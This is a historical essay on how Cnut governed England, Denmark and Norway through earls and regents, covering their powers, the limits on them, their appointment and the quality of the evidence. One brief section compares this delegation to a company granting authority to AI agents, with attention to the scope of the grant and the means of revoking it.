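# Rule through deputies in Cnut's North Sea Empire and the delegation of authority to AI agents

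## What was Cnut's empire, and who governed it in the king's absence?

Cnut, also spelled Canute, was the son of a Danish king. He became king of England in 1016, of Denmark in about 1018 and of Norway in 1028, and died in November 1035. Modern historians call his lands the North Sea Empire, a name not used at the time. They were separate kingdoms, divided by sea, with their own laws and assemblies but the same ruler. Cnut could be in only one at a time, so someone had to govern the others for him.

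### How Cnut came to rule three kingdoms

Eleanor Parker's *A Short History of the Danish Conquest* describes two Danish conquests of England in quick succession. Cnut's father, Svein Forkbeard, drove out the English king Æthelred in 1013 but died within weeks of taking the throne. The English nobles called Æthelred back, and Cnut, young and untried, retreated to Denmark. He returned with a large fleet in 1015. Æthelred died in April 1016, and his son Edmund Ironside fought Cnut across southern England until Cnut won the battle of Assandun, in Essex, on 18 October. The two kings then split the country. Edmund kept Wessex, the old royal heartland in the south, and Cnut took everything north of the Thames. Edmund died on 30 November, and Cnut became king of all England.

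Cnut spent the next two years making himself safe. In 1018 the English paid a tribute of 72,000 pounds, and London paid a further 10,500. Cnut then sent much of his army home and kept forty ships. That year Danes and English agreed at Oxford to live under the laws of Edgar, Æthelred's father. These details come from the annals collected on the website *Danish England*, which presents them alongside later, often contradictory accounts.

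Cnut inherited Denmark after the death of his brother Harald, but Norway took longer to gain. Its king, Olaf Haraldsson, allied with the king of Sweden and fought Cnut's forces at the Holy River in Sweden, probably in 1026. Cnut then sent gold and silver to discontented Norwegian nobles, arrived in Norway with fifty ships in 1028, and drove Olaf out.

### Why the absences were long

Cnut was away from England for four long periods in about ten years. The *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, a set of year-by-year annals in English, records that he spent the whole winter of 1019–20 in Denmark. He left England with his ships in 1022 and returned in 1023, fought in Scandinavia in the mid-1020s, and went to Norway in 1028.

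After attending the emperor's coronation in Rome in 1027, Cnut wrote to his English subjects about his return. In the translation in danmarkshistorien.dk's *Knud den Stores brev af 1027*, he tells them that he must first go to Denmark to make peace, and will sail for England in the summer, as soon as he has a fleet ready. Because he needed the right season and a fleet to get home, he could not hurry back if a deputy misbehaved, and news of the misbehaviour also had to cross the sea to reach him.

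The sea could also remove the deputy. Snorri Sturluson, an Icelandic historian of the thirteenth century, tells how Cnut's governor in Norway, Earl Hakon, visited England in 1029, sailed for home late in the autumn and never arrived. Norway had no ruler that winter, and the exiled Olaf took this as his chance to return. (He died in the attempt, at the battle of Stiklestad in 1030.)

The known arrangements for governing in the king's absence are these:

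| Kingdom | When | Who governed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1019–20 | Earl Thorkell, probably | Cnut's letter of 1019–20 |
| England | 1027 | Councillors whom Cnut does not name | Cnut's letter of 1027 |
| Denmark | from 1023 | Thorkell, also guardian of one of Cnut's sons | *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, one manuscript |
| Denmark | by 1026 | Earl Ulf, Cnut's brother-in-law, with the boy Harthacnut | Snorri |
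| Norway | 1028–29 | Earl Hakon | Snorri |
| Norway | from 1030 | Ælfgifu of Northampton, Cnut's first wife, with their son Svein | Snorri |

A regent governs a whole kingdom for an absent king. Modern writers sometimes call Cnut's regents viceroys, but that word appears in no source of his time. Even "regent" may be too definite for England. In the letter he sent home in 1019–20 (*Knud den Stores brev til det engelske folk 1019-1020*, danmarkshistorien.dk), Cnut greets Thorkell by name ahead of the other earls and gives him a task of his own, so historians infer that Thorkell was in charge. Cnut singles out no such person in his letter of 1027.

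### The officers under the king

England already had a working government in 1016. The historian Timothy Reuter compared it to a car. It needed a driver, but "anyone who knew how to drive could drive it". Ryan Lavelle, in *Cnut, King of the English, 1017–19*, quotes the comparison and partly accepts it, adding that Cnut chose to rule through this government when he might have ruled from the north, as earlier Viking kings had done.

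The main unit of this government was the shire, a district with its own court, where the bishop and the king's chief lay officer had to sit. Before Cnut, this officer was the ealdorman, who had charge of one or more shires. Under Cnut, the title was replaced by "earl", a governor the king appointed over a large region. Below the earl, reeves managed the king's estates, dues and justice locally, and the reeve of a whole shire became the sheriff. A thegn was a landholder of noble rank, lower than an earl, who owed service to the king or another lord. A writ was a short sealed letter to a shire court and its officers. One of Cnut's writs opens by greeting the bishops, earls and reeves "in each shire", as the online charter catalogue Electronic Sawyer translates it.

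Housecarls were the paid warriors of a king's or an earl's household. How official they were is uncertain. According to Lavelle, James Campbell considered them part of the machinery of the state, while Nicholas Hooper considered them a private following, though both relied mostly on an episode from 1041, six years after Cnut's death.

### The division of 1017

The *Chronicle* entry for 1017 records that Cnut divided England into four. He kept Wessex for himself. East Anglia went to Thorkell the Tall, a Danish commander who had fought for Æthelred before he joined Cnut. Mercia, the midlands, went to Eadric Streona, an English ealdorman who had changed sides twice in the war. Northumbria, the far north, went to Eric Hakonarson, a Norwegian earl and one of Cnut's most experienced supporters.

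The arrangement changed less than the entry suggests. Eadric had already been ealdorman of Mercia under Æthelred, and according to Parker, Cnut had put Eric over Northumbria in 1016, in place of the murdered Uhtred. East Anglia had the only obvious gap, since Ulfkell Snilling, one of its leading men, had died at Assandun. Lavelle reads the arrangement as a sign of strength, because Cnut held the south, where royal authority really lay, and may have had effective control of more of England than any king before him.

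The fourfold division did not last either, as there were at least six earls within about a year. The evidence comes from charters, the formal records of royal grants, which ended with a list of witnesses in order of rank. The table *Attestations of earls during the reigns of Cnut, Harald, and Harthacnut* compiles these lists. In one from 1018, Godwine, an Englishman who would later be earl of Wessex, is sixth among the earls.

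Historians disagree about where the earl's office came from. One view is that Cnut brought it from Scandinavia and reorganized England into semi-independent provinces on the pattern he knew. The word "earl" is related to the Norse *jarl*, a chieftain who ruled a territory on a king's behalf. Snorri gives the clearest description of such a system, in a saga about a Norwegian king who set a jarl over every district to administer the law and collect dues. But that king lived more than three centuries before Snorri, so the passage is poor evidence of what Cnut intended.

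The other view is that an earl was an ealdorman with a new title. *Cnut's conquest and the destruction of the royal kindred* (1991), a chapter by Robin Fleming, describes this as the received opinion. On this view, the earls' powers and regions matched those of the ealdormen, and historians generally attribute the few changes, such as larger regions and more delegation, to the military needs of the northern empire.

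Texts from Cnut's early years suggest that his earls held the same office as the earlier ealdormen. In his letter of 1019–20, Cnut greets "all his earls" and a few lines later gives orders to "all my ealdormen". The *Chronicle* still calls Eadric an ealdorman in 1017 and Æthelweard one in 1020. The two words do not seem to have meant different jobs to the people using them. This evidence does not show whether the job grew later in the reign. If the office stayed largely the same, Cnut inherited most of the limits on his earls with it and deserves less credit for designing them.

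### How far to trust the evidence

The *Chronicle* is the main source, but it is thin. Parker argues that someone in the south, perhaps in London, wrote the annals for the conquest as a single narrative early in Cnut's reign, and that this writer was ready to blame English commanders and knew less about the north. Most entries for the reign itself are only a sentence or two long. The surviving manuscripts also differ. Only one reports that Thorkell received Denmark in 1023, and only one describes the battle at the Holy River, under 1025. The dates are not always reliable either. The *Chronicle* puts Cnut's journey to Rome in 1031, although he was certainly there at Easter 1027. Project Gutenberg's *The Anglo-Saxon Chronicle*, which prints variant versions together, gives both 1039 and 1040 for the death of King Harold, Cnut's son and successor. The *Chronicle* places Uhtred's death in 1016,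 but it may have happened in 1018 or 1019; Lavelle finds the case for the later date sensible.

Charters are better evidence of rank and presence at court. Thorkell heads the earls in all seven witness lists from 1018 and 1019, Eric in the three from about 1022, and Godwine in every one from about 1023 onwards. This fits the *Chronicle*, a different kind of record, which reports that Cnut outlawed Thorkell in November 1021. But no charter reliably dates from Cnut's first year, and churches copied, improved and sometimes forged the documents that protected their land. Electronic Sawyer notes doubts about a writ in which Cnut confirms the rights of the priests of St Paul's in London. A forged charter may still carry a witness list copied from a genuine one, so historians cautiously use even suspect lists.

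A genuine charter can also mislead, because it gives the winner's side. In 1019 Cnut took back an estate at Drayton, in Hampshire, from a young man he had granted it to, and gave it to the New Minster, a monastery in Winchester. The charter calls the young man inconstant and his documents fraudulent. Based on the earlier leases, Lavelle thinks the young man may have had a good claim.

Law codes have a different weakness because they record what ought to happen, not necessarily what did. Archbishop Wulfstan of York drafted much of Cnut's legislation, and it reflects Wulfstan's ideals throughout. There are two main codes, one on church matters and one on secular matters. According to WordDisk's *Laws of Cnut*, the oldest manuscripts date from the mid-eleventh century.

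Cnut's two letters are the closest we have to his own words, and the best evidence for what he told his deputies to do. They are also public statements by a king who wanted to look just and successful. The letter of 1027 survives only in Latin, in the works of twelfth-century chroniclers, and it gives Cnut the title king of the Norwegians a year before he conquered Norway. *Danish England* suggests that someone changed the title later.

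In the early 1040s Cnut's widow, Emma, commissioned the *Encomium Emmae Reginae*, a Latin work in praise of her. The Flemish monk who wrote it had informants at court, but he was highly selective and never mentions that Emma had been married to Æthelred before she married Cnut. The twelfth-century chroniclers, among them John of Worcester (whom older books call Florence), William of Malmesbury and Henry of Huntingdon, had access to texts that no longer exist, but they also liked a good story. These sources give three versions of Eadric's death: by the axe, by strangling in a room above the Thames, and by a beheading that left his head on London's highest tower. They all agree that Cnut had him killed, so we can safely accept that point.

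The skalds, the Norse court poets, performed for Cnut in his lifetime, but their verse is cryptic and meant to flatter, so it is most useful for checking other sources. One poet describes princes from Fife submitting to Cnut, which supports the *Chronicle*'s report that the Scottish king did so. The long prose histories of Scandinavia, by Snorri and by the Dane Saxo Grammaticus, were written some two centuries after the events. They give the fullest accounts of the regents in Denmark and Norway, but they contradict each other on basic points, including which side Earl Ulf took at the Holy River. The evidence for the English earls is therefore more reliable than the evidence for the Scandinavian regents, and any conclusion about loyalty in Denmark or Norway deserves less confidence.

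### Principals, agents and the claim to be tested

Economists would call Cnut a principal, the party for whom something is done, and his deputies agents, the parties that do it. Suppose a landowner living abroad hires a manager to sell the harvest. The owner sees the money that arrives but not the market. If the sum is small, prices may have been low, or the manager may have been lazy or kept some of the money. The owner cannot tell which, and the manager knows that. Moral hazard is the risk that an agent who cannot be fully watched will serve itself at the principal's expense.

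While Cnut was in Denmark, he was in the landowner's position and Thorkell, in England, was in the manager's. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps on someone's behalf, is also in the manager's position. A company may let an agent read its mail, change its software or pay its suppliers, and may run more agents at once than its staff can follow. The company has to decide the scope of the grant, meaning the actions and resources it covers. It also needs a means of revocation, or withdrawing the authority, that will still work when something has gone wrong. Rulers with distant governors had to settle the same matters, and their failures are on record. The comparison has limits, since an earl had his own land, kinsmen and armed followers, and could not be halted with a typed command.

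Of the three men who received regions from Cnut in 1017, he had Eadric killed before the year was out and outlawed Thorkell four years later. These removals cast doubt on a common summary of his government, in which the earls held office at the king's pleasure, had no independent power, and stayed loyal. That summary would suggest that authority is safe to hand out widely if the giver can take it back at will. But either the earls were less dependable than the summary allows, or Cnut did not trust dependable men, and anyone who delegates would draw a different lesson from each possibility.

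## What could an earl do, and what was reserved to the king?

The claim that Cnut's earls had no independent power is based on the view that an earl could not issue coins, levy a tax or own a court. The limit on coinage is well supported. The limits on tax and courts are roughly right, but kings made exceptions to them. Earls also gained power in ways that had little to do with their office.

No surviving text lists an earl's duties. The closest is a complaint attributed to Æthelwine, ealdorman of East Anglia (d. 992), in a twelfth-century chronicle from Ramsey Abbey. He says royal service exhausts him, and names military expeditions, soldiers' pay, judging pleas, prosecuting the guilty and other public business. Blanchard (2016), in *The Late Anglo-Saxon Royal Agent*, compares this list with other sources and finds some truth in it. Much of the evidence predates Cnut's reign, so it describes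 the office his earls inherited, which Cnut may have changed.

### Leading the levies

Command in war was the oldest of an earl's duties. In the *Chronicle*'s ninth-century annals, each ealdorman leads the men of one shire into battle. By the eleventh century an earl led the levies of several shires. Latimer (1982), in *The Earls in Henry II's Reign*, describes the sheriff as the earl's deputy in war, commanding smaller forces, perhaps those of one shire. Both men led their troops on the king's behalf.

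The best description of a levy comes from Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of 1086, which records the earlier custom in Berkshire. Land there was assessed in hides for both taxes and service. When the king called out an army, every five hides sent one soldier. Each hide gave him four shillings for two months, twenty shillings in all, and none of this money went to the king. Blanchard suggests that the earl may have had to make sure his men were paid, which would explain one item in Æthelwine's complaint. But all the evidence for this postdates 1066, and Blanchard admits that earls may never have had the duty.

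The earl commanded these men, but they answered to the king if they stayed at home. In his second law code, translated as *Dooms of Canute (1020-34)*, Cnut lists the fine for neglecting army service among the rights he keeps for himself. The fine was 120 shillings in the parts of England under English law. The levies may have been aware that the king had authority over them separate from the earl's. Latimer notes that Earl Godwine had difficulty keeping his levies with him when he faced a later king, Edward the Confessor, in 1051.

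### Presiding and prosecuting

The rule that the bishop and the ealdorman must sit in the shire court goes back at least to King Edgar, who reigned from 959 to 975. In the translation *Dooms of Edgar (946-63)*, he orders the court to meet twice a year and the two men to administer church and secular law. Cnut repeated the order and allowed extra sessions when the shire needed them.

Records of two cases from Cnut's reign show what presiding meant in practice. In Herefordshire, the bishop and an earl named Ranig head the list of those present at a dispute over land. The sheriff and Tofi the Proud, who had come as the king's messenger, were also there. One of the parties granted the disputed land to a kinswoman, the wife of a local landowner called Thurkil the White. Thurkil then asked the thegns of the shire, rather than the earl, the bishop or the sheriff, to accept the grant. Latimer concludes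 that the thegns were probably the most important part of the court.

In the Worcestershire case, Earl Leofwine comes first among the men who gave judgment. The bishop of Worcester, who had an interest in the dispute, is not among them. Latimer infers that a presiding officer could lose his place in a case that affected him personally, and doubts that either the earl or the bishop could easily change the course of customary law.

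It is unclear how often earls attended the shire courts. An earl with five shires would have had to attend at least ten sessions a year, as well as the king's assemblies. Blanchard finds little evidence that earls and bishops kept to this timetable.

The fullest account of an ealdorman pursuing offenders also involves Æthelwine, and comes from the *Liber Eliensis*, a history of Ely Abbey written after the Norman Conquest. A man called Beahmund and his kinsmen had taken over an estate that the abbey claimed, and they refused many summonses from the local court. The abbot kept complaining until Æthelwine called a large meeting at Cambridge, before twenty-four judges. The judges gave the abbey the estate and compensation, and ordered Beahmund's family to pay a fine to the king.

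Æthelwine convened the court after the defendants had ignored a lesser one, but the judges decided the case. Blanchard warns that Æthelwine may have been more active than most ealdormen, since he held office for a long time and was friendly with the monasteries that kept the records.

An ealdorman could also provide armed help. Under the laws of King Alfred, who died in 899, a man too weak to besiege an enemy in his house could ask the ealdorman for support. If the ealdorman refused, the man had to go to the king before he started a fight.

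### Negotiating

Kings used ealdormen and bishops as envoys to the Vikings. In 994 Æthelred sent Bishop Ælfheah and Ealdorman Æthelweard to fetch the Viking leader Olaf, while the English sent hostages to his ships. In 1002 he sent Ealdorman Leofsige to arrange a truce and a payment. After the battle of Assandun in 1016, Eadric Streona and other councillors advised Edmund and Cnut to make peace, and probably took part in the talks.

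Kings seem to have sent churchmen on missions to foreign courts more often than they sent earls. In 1013, for example, a bishop and an abbot accompanied Æthelred's family to Normandy. Blanchard suggests that bishops may have found it easier to leave their posts for long periods because other bishops could stand in for them. An earl was harder to spare when he had levies to lead.

The king or his assembly decided to seek terms before the missions of 994 and 1002, and the envoys arranged the details. A treaty from the same decade gave ealdormen more freedom than these envoys had, and it is directly relevant to the limit on taxation.

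### Who could raise a tax?

Geld was a land tax that the king raised to pay tribute or troops. The power to impose it was separate from the power to collect it.

The decision belonged to the king, but he made it with his councillors, who included the ealdormen. The *Chronicle* describes Æthelred and his councillors agreeing several times between 991 and 1012 to pay the Vikings. An ealdorman could therefore argue for or against a tax on the whole kingdom, even though he had no general right to impose one on his own region.

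Ealdormen may also have helped to bring in the money. In 1012 Eadric and the other chief councillors came to London before Easter and stayed until the whole tribute of 48,000 pounds had arrived, after Easter. Blanchard suggests that they may have been checking that their own regions' shares arrived safely, or may have travelled with the money. Both are guesses, and the laws suggest that reeves gathered taxes locally. Kings could also bypass the earls, as Harthacnut did when he sent housecarls to collect a tax at Worcester in 1041.

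According to a narrative on *Danish England*, the English magnates who accepted Cnut as king swore to obey him and to raise taxes to pay his army. The oath did not give them power to tax for their own purposes.

The treaty that Æthelred made with Olaf in the early 990s, however, confirmed a general peace on terms that Archbishop Sigeric and two ealdormen, Æthelweard and Ælfric, had already arranged. In the translation Blanchard quotes, the three men had the king's permission to "purchase peace for the areas which they had rule over, under the king".

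Whether to fight an invader or pay him was normally the king's decision, but these men made it for their own regions. The king's consent kept the arrangement lawful, but his deputies then set the terms. The treaty dates from the reign before Cnut's, so it is evidence of what an English king could permit in an emergency but doesn't show what Cnut permitted. It still rules out the strong claim that the king always controlled public money and peace-making.

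### Why earls could not issue coins

The limit on coinage was much firmer. To make a penny, a moneyer placed a blank piece of silver between two engraved metal stamps, called dies, and struck it with a hammer. Moneyers worked in towns across England, often far from the king, but Baxter explains in *The limits of the late Anglo-Saxon state* that the production of dies was centralized. A moneyer could work at a distance because he needed only dies cut to the approved design, which he could not lawfully choose himself.

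The king could also order a recoinage, in which a new type of penny replaced the old one. Each recoinage required new dies, which gave the king a recurring check on the mints, because anyone who kept old dies would soon be striking outdated coins. Edgar had already ordered that one coinage be valid throughout his kingdom and that nobody refuse it.

Baxter lists the central dies and the recoinages among the things William the Conqueror took over with little change after 1066. Because Edgar's law came before Cnut and William's practice came after him, Cnut very likely ran the same system, although neither source describes his mints directly.

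The king controlled the coinage but did not always keep all the profit. In 1086 Hugh de Grantmesnil, a Norman lord, received a third of the king's income from the moneyers of Leicester. Latimer takes this as a clue to which kinds of revenue kings shared with local officers. Hugh could profit from the mint without any say over what it struck, and an earl may have been able to do the same.

### Presiding in a court and owning one

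The shire court belonged to the king, even when an earl presided in it. If the earl had owned the court, he could have summoned people to it in his own name, controlled its judgments and kept its fines.

English kings issued charters and writs granting landholders a right that looks like ownership, called "sake and soke" or just "soke", over particular estates or people. Historians have disagreed about how much this right included. An editor's note in *Dooms of Canute (1020-34)* defines soke as either jurisdiction over certain persons or the profits of justice in certain places. Baxter follows the legal historian Patrick Wormald in taking the narrower view, and finds little if any evidence of private justice in late Anglo-Saxon England. On this view, a royal court heard the case against a man who lived on an estate with soke, and the lord of the estate collected any fine.

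Cnut's code sets a separate payment for Danish thegns who had soke, so men well below an earl in rank could have it too. An earl with soke over an estate presumably had it as a landholder, and it gave him no authority over the rest of his region.

Cnut kept the income from the most serious offences for himself. In Wessex and Mercia, these offences were breach of the king's personal protection, attacks on houses, ambush and neglect of army service. He kept a similar list in the Danelaw, the north and east of England, where Danish custom was strong. Both lists gave the king these rights "unless he wishes to honour some one in particular", so the income was his by default, but he could grant it to someone else.

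### The third penny

Earls also received a third of certain royal fines, tolls or other dues, and the king kept the rest. Later generations called the earl's share the third penny.

The clearest figures come from Domesday Book. In Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire, a breach of the king's peace led to a fine of £8 on each of eighteen hundreds, which were subdivisions of a shire. The king received the fines from twelve hundreds (£96) and the earl received those from the other six (£48), a third of the total.

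Clause 15.2 of Cnut's second code, as modern editions number it, is harder to interpret. Anyone in the area under English law who refused to accept just law and just judgment owed 120 shillings to the king, 60 to the earl or 30 to the hundred, depending on who had a right to payment. He might owe all three.

This clause sets three separate penalties rather than dividing a single fine, though Blanchard presents it as a clear example of the third penny. If all three penalties were due, they totalled 210 shillings, and the earl's 60 was two sevenths of that. If only the king and the earl had a claim, the earl received a third, 60 shillings out of 180. This two-to-one ratio between king and earl may reflect the same idea as the third penny, but the clause does not prove that Cnut's earls regularly took a third of the shire court's fines.

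One version of Cnut's laws gives the earl the third penny in places with a market and from the punishment of thieves, but its text dates from the late eleventh or early twelfth century. Latimer calls the earlier evidence for the earl's share of the shire court's profits slight and problematic, and warns against assuming that the share existed everywhere. Before the Conquest, the sheriff, not the earl, had the third penny of the town at Exeter and Shrewsbury. At Worcester the king, the earl and the bishop each took a third of the town's payments.

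An earl's share of the fines, where he had one, gave him a reason to attend to the king's business. Blanchard notes that the law offered an ealdorman no visible reward for going to court, so the fines may have drawn him there. But a man who profits from fines also has a reason to want convictions. Baxter describes a partial safeguard against other lords with the same motive. Free men could choose a lord to protect them, and most who had the chance chose one who did not hold soke over them.

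### What the laws leave out

Cnut's laws give little detail about what he wanted his earls to do. Blanchard compared the law codes from the seventh century to the eleventh and found that the later ones mention ealdormen and earls less often. Most of the clauses that do mention them concern their high status and contain little about their duties.

Cnut fixed the compensation for breaking an ealdorman's surety, a formal guarantee, at two pounds, the same as for a bishop's. He also set an earl's heriot, the payment due to his lord when the earl died, at eight horses, four helmets, four mail shirts, eight spears, eight shields, four swords and gold worth £25. A thegn close to the king owed a quarter as much gold. From these rules we can learn how important an earl was and that he owed his king military equipment, but not what he did from day to day.

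Earlier kings had been more specific. In the late seventh century, King Ine ruled that an ealdorman who let a thief escape should lose his office unless the king pardoned him. Blanchard found no comparable threat to ealdormen in any later code, although kings continued to threaten reeves. This may be because reeves misused their powers more often, or because ealdormen took little part in local affairs. If the laws don't mention a power, that doesn't prove an earl lacked it, because they also leave out tasks that we know ealdormen performed, such as negotiating with invaders.

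### Power beyond the office

The three limits all concern formal powers, but an earl also had other kinds of power. Baxter distinguishes a state's institutions from the personal ties that work alongside them, such as kinship, friendship and lordship. Earls were officers in a network that included sheriffs, reeves and moneyers, and they were also lords who could attract men of their own.

Earls gained followers through commendation, in which a free man chose a lord and submitted to him in return for protection. Domesday Book shows that lords with the most influence at the king's court attracted a disproportionate number of these followers. The king did not assign these men to the earl, but they came partly because the earl stood well with the king, and an earl who lost royal favour might lose his appeal. Baxter therefore sees lordship as generally supporting royal government.

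In his book on the earls of Mercia, *Lordship and Power in Late Anglo-Saxon England* (2020), Baxter argues that earls had considerable military, administrative and political powers but were insecure. They could lose territory or be exiled, and they held most of their estates only while they held office. To compensate, they used lordship and gifts to churches to build local networks of support. On this account, the king's power to dismiss earls also gave them a reason to build support that did not depend on their office.

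Most of the evidence for these networks comes from Domesday Book and describes the years just before 1066, so it is a weaker guide to Cnut's first earls, some of whom were newcomers who lost their regions within a few years. The claim that an earl had no independent power may be truer of these first earls than of the families who held office a generation later.

| Power | Who held it | How good the evidence is |
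|---|---|---|
| Leading the shire levies | The earl, for the king, with the sheriff as deputy | Good for command; details of service and pay come from after 1066 |
| Fines for missing army service | The king, unless he granted them away | Good: Cnut's own code |
| Presiding in the shire court | The earl and the bishop together | Good: laws of Edgar and Cnut and two cases from Cnut's reign, but attendance is uncertain |
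| Prosecuting offenders | The earl, among others, with the court giving judgment | Thin: mainly earlier laws and later monastic histories |
| Making truces | The king, through ealdormen and bishops; ealdormen for their own regions with his leave | Good for Æthelred's reign, weak for Cnut's |
| Controlling the coinage | The king | Good before and after Cnut; less direct for his own reign |
| Deciding on a geld | The king, advised by councillors who included the earls | Good, mainly from Æthelred's reign |
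| Collecting a geld | Reeves locally, perhaps with help from earls | Thin for the earls' part |
| Owning a court | Probably nobody except the king | Fair, but it depends on what "soke" meant |
| Profits from particular estates or people | The king, or any lord to whom he granted soke | Good that such grants existed |
| The third penny | Often the earl, sometimes a sheriff or bishop | Fair from Domesday Book, slight before it |
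| Gathering personal followers | Any lord, including an earl | Good for 1066, weak for Cnut's early years |

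## How were earls appointed, moved and removed?

The king chose his earls, and an earl's son had no right to inherit the earldom. In that sense Cnut's earls held office at his pleasure. But kings drew most of their earls from a few families, and no set procedure for dismissing an earl is known. In the far north, the king may not have appointed the earl.

### Birth, service and the king's choice

Blanchard traced the careers of ealdormen and earls from about 950 to 1066, largely through the witness lists of charters. Many of these careers began when an ealdorman introduced his son or younger brother at court. The younger man then started to witness charters among the thegns, often next to his relatives. When a post became vacant, the king might give him his father's region, a different region or nothing.

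Other ealdormen had no close relative in high office. Blanchard says they rose by merit, using the word for anything else that brought them to the king's notice. Leofsige of Essex had served as a lower royal official. Others had influence in their home district or a daughter who married the king. Birth and merit often overlapped, since a well-connected young man might also prove himself in a junior post.

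Family ties to the king did not guarantee office. In 964 King Edgar married the daughter of Ordgar, a Devon landholder, and made Ordgar an ealdorman the same year. When Ordgar died in 971, his son Ordulf did not succeed him. The post seems to have stood empty for four or five years before a man from another family received it. Ordulf may have been too young in 971, but his nephew Æthelred became king in 978. Ordulf was regularly at court for more than twenty years, yet he was at most a high-reeve, a royal officer ranking below an ealdorman.

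Five families dominated the period, three of them in the tenth century. The most powerful of the three descended from Æthelfrith, an ealdorman in Mercia, and produced seven ealdormen in three generations. One was Æthelwine of East Anglia, whose three sons never rose above the rank of thegn. No family that depended on royal appointment stayed at the top for more than four generations, and Blanchard takes this turnover as a sign that kings had a real choice. Turnover alone is weak evidence of that, because some ealdormen, such as Byrhtnoth of Essex, left no sons to appoint. Better evidence is that the king passed over Ordulf and Æthelwine's sons when they were available.

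Appointments also varied by region. East Anglia was rich and exposed to attack from the sea, and kings usually gave it to men from elsewhere. An outsider depended on the king for land there, and he could find supporters most quickly by marrying into a local family. In Mercia, kings mostly appointed local men. They nearly always kept an ealdorman in central Wessex, where their own power was centred, but before Godwine's family, no two members of the same family held that post. Blanchard thinks this stopped any family from building a base there.

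The regions had no fixed boundaries. Ælfhere became one of several ealdormen in Mercia in 956 and took over the others' areas as they died. Godwine started with eastern Wessex in about 1018 and eventually held all of Wessex. A king could also leave a region without an earl. After Cnut outlawed Thorkell in 1021, East Anglia had no known earl until 1045, although a royal official named Osgot Clapa may have run it for much of that time.

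### Cnut's new men

Cnut could fill many posts in 1016 without dismissing anyone, because several ealdormen had died in battle and Æthelred had exiled or killed others. He gave many of the vacancies to Scandinavians, including Thorkell, Eric, Eilifr in Gloucestershire and Ranig in Herefordshire. These men owed their positions to him and had no ties to the exiled heirs of the old English dynasty.

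Below the earls, Cnut seems to have replaced the people around him more thoroughly than the country's landowners. *Changing Thegns* (1984), a study of Cnut's effect on the English aristocracy, compares the thegns who witnessed Æthelred's charters with those who witnessed Cnut's. It finds that they were probably different men, even where the names match, though so many thegns shared the same few names that nobody can be certain. However, Cnut does not seem to have given his soldiers large English estates. Only four of his surviving grants went to known housecarls. Domesday Book records just thirty-three instances of housecarls holding land in 1066, and none of their estates was large.

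During the 1020s Cnut relied more on Englishmen. Robin Fleming, whom Lavelle quotes, describes men like Godwine as "short on family histories but long on personal loyalty". Godwine's father was probably Wulfnoth, a thegn. The general trend is clear, but Blanchard slightly overstates it when she writes that all of Cnut's officials were English by the time he died in 1035. Her own list of northern earls includes Siward, a Scandinavian who took office in southern Northumbria by 1033 and kept it until 1055.

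A king had good reason to promote men from modest families. Blanchard makes this point about some of Æthelred's appointments. A man with no relatives in high office was more likely to follow the king's orders than to pursue his family's aims. The advantage wore off as an earl grew powerful and had sons of his own to promote.

### How Leofwine's family kept its place

Leofwine became an ealdorman in the south-west midlands in 994. He was still in office after Cnut's conquest, although the *Chronicle*'s account of the fourfold division leaves him out. Cnut had Leofwine's son Northman killed in 1017 but kept Leofwine in office, and he last witnessed a charter in 1023. Another son, Leofric, later became earl of Mercia. Leofric's son and grandson were earls after him, so the family held high office for four generations, from 994 to 1071.

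*Danish England* points out that Northman witnessed a charter of 1017 as a thegn, so he probably had no ealdorman's post for Leofric to inherit, although John of Worcester says that Cnut made Leofric an ealdorman in Northman's place. *Danish England* also notes that the first reliable record of Leofric as earl dates from 1032. He is missing from the earlier witness lists in *Attestations of earls during the reigns of Cnut, Harald, and Harthacnut*, but appears in all sixteen from 1032 to 1042, in first or second place in all but one.

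Blanchard puts Leofric's appointment somewhat earlier, in the late 1020s. Even so, several years probably passed between his father leaving office and Leofric becoming an earl. He was almost certainly sheriff of Worcestershire before his promotion, under one of Cnut's Scandinavian earls. His brother Eadwine was probably a sheriff too, but never became an earl.

Cnut could have left Leofric in the lower post. Blanchard suggests that Æthelred may have used reeveships to test men's competence and loyalty before giving them higher office, and Leofric's career would fit the same practice under Cnut. Leofric's birth probably brought him to the king's attention, but he seems to have had to wait and serve before he became an earl.

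### The house of Bamburgh

The main exception to royal appointment was the house of Bamburgh, which held the part of Northumbria north of the river Tees. Its members appear in the sources as high-reeves, ealdormen or earls from the middle of the tenth century until 1041. Blanchard sees good reason to think that kings appointed them only when they also received the land south of the Tees.

Kings had more say over who governed southern Northumbria. Between 966 and 1006, three ealdormen with no known link to Bamburgh governed it in turn. Uhtred of Bamburgh then governed both the north and the south until his murder, after which Cnut's earl Eric governed the south.

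If later sources are right, the family kept its hold on the north under Cnut despite the murder. *Scandinavian Britain*, an older general history, describes the far north as still in the family's hands, first under Uhtred's son Ealdred and then under Ealdred's brother Eadwulf, while Siward governed the south. Siward married Ealdred's daughter. Our only sources for Ealdred were written after 1066, and it is not clear that he took over immediately when his father died.

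The lords of Bamburgh, in the far north, did not really hold office at the king's pleasure. Cnut had given men like Godwine their regions, but the lords of Bamburgh already had theirs, and he could do little more than recognize them or fight them. Their house outlasted all the families whom the king appointed, and Blanchard suggests that its distance from the court may have protected it.

### The land that came with the office

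An earl needed land to support his household and reward his followers. Some of this land belonged to his family. For example, Ælfgar, an ealdorman of Essex in the 940s, left estates in Essex and Suffolk in his will. But Baxter thinks most of an earl's land consisted of "comital manors", estates in each shire for the use of whoever was earl, which the king could easily transfer from one earl to the next. If so, an earl who lost his post also lost most of his income.

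The English already distinguished between temporary and permanent landholding. Baxter and John Blair begin *Land Tenure and Royal Patronage in the Early English Kingdom* (2006) with a passage from King Alfred's version of a work by St Augustine. In it, a man builds a farm on land leased from his lord and hopes one day to earn "bookland and eternal inheritance" through his lord's kindness. Bookland was land granted by charter, which the holder could normally leave to anyone he chose. In Baxter's view, an earl's official estates were closer to leased land.

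The evidence for comital manors is indirect. Domesday Book shows that certain earls were vastly richer than other nobles. Earldoms also changed hands and shape very quickly under Edward the Confessor (1042–1066). Edward appointed twelve earls, only two of whom succeeded to their fathers' earldoms, and Oxfordshire had as many as seven earls in seventeen years. It is hard to see how Edward could have made so many changes if he had to find new estates for each incoming earl. A standing stock of manors in every shire would have spared him from doing so. Baxter assumes this stock existed because it makes the pattern easiest to understand, which is weaker support than a text stating the rule.

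The evidence for this model comes from the decades after Cnut's death, so it should be applied to his reign with caution. The model seems likely to fit his Scandinavian earls, who would have had little English land except what he gave them, but nobody has shown that he gave it only for their time in office.

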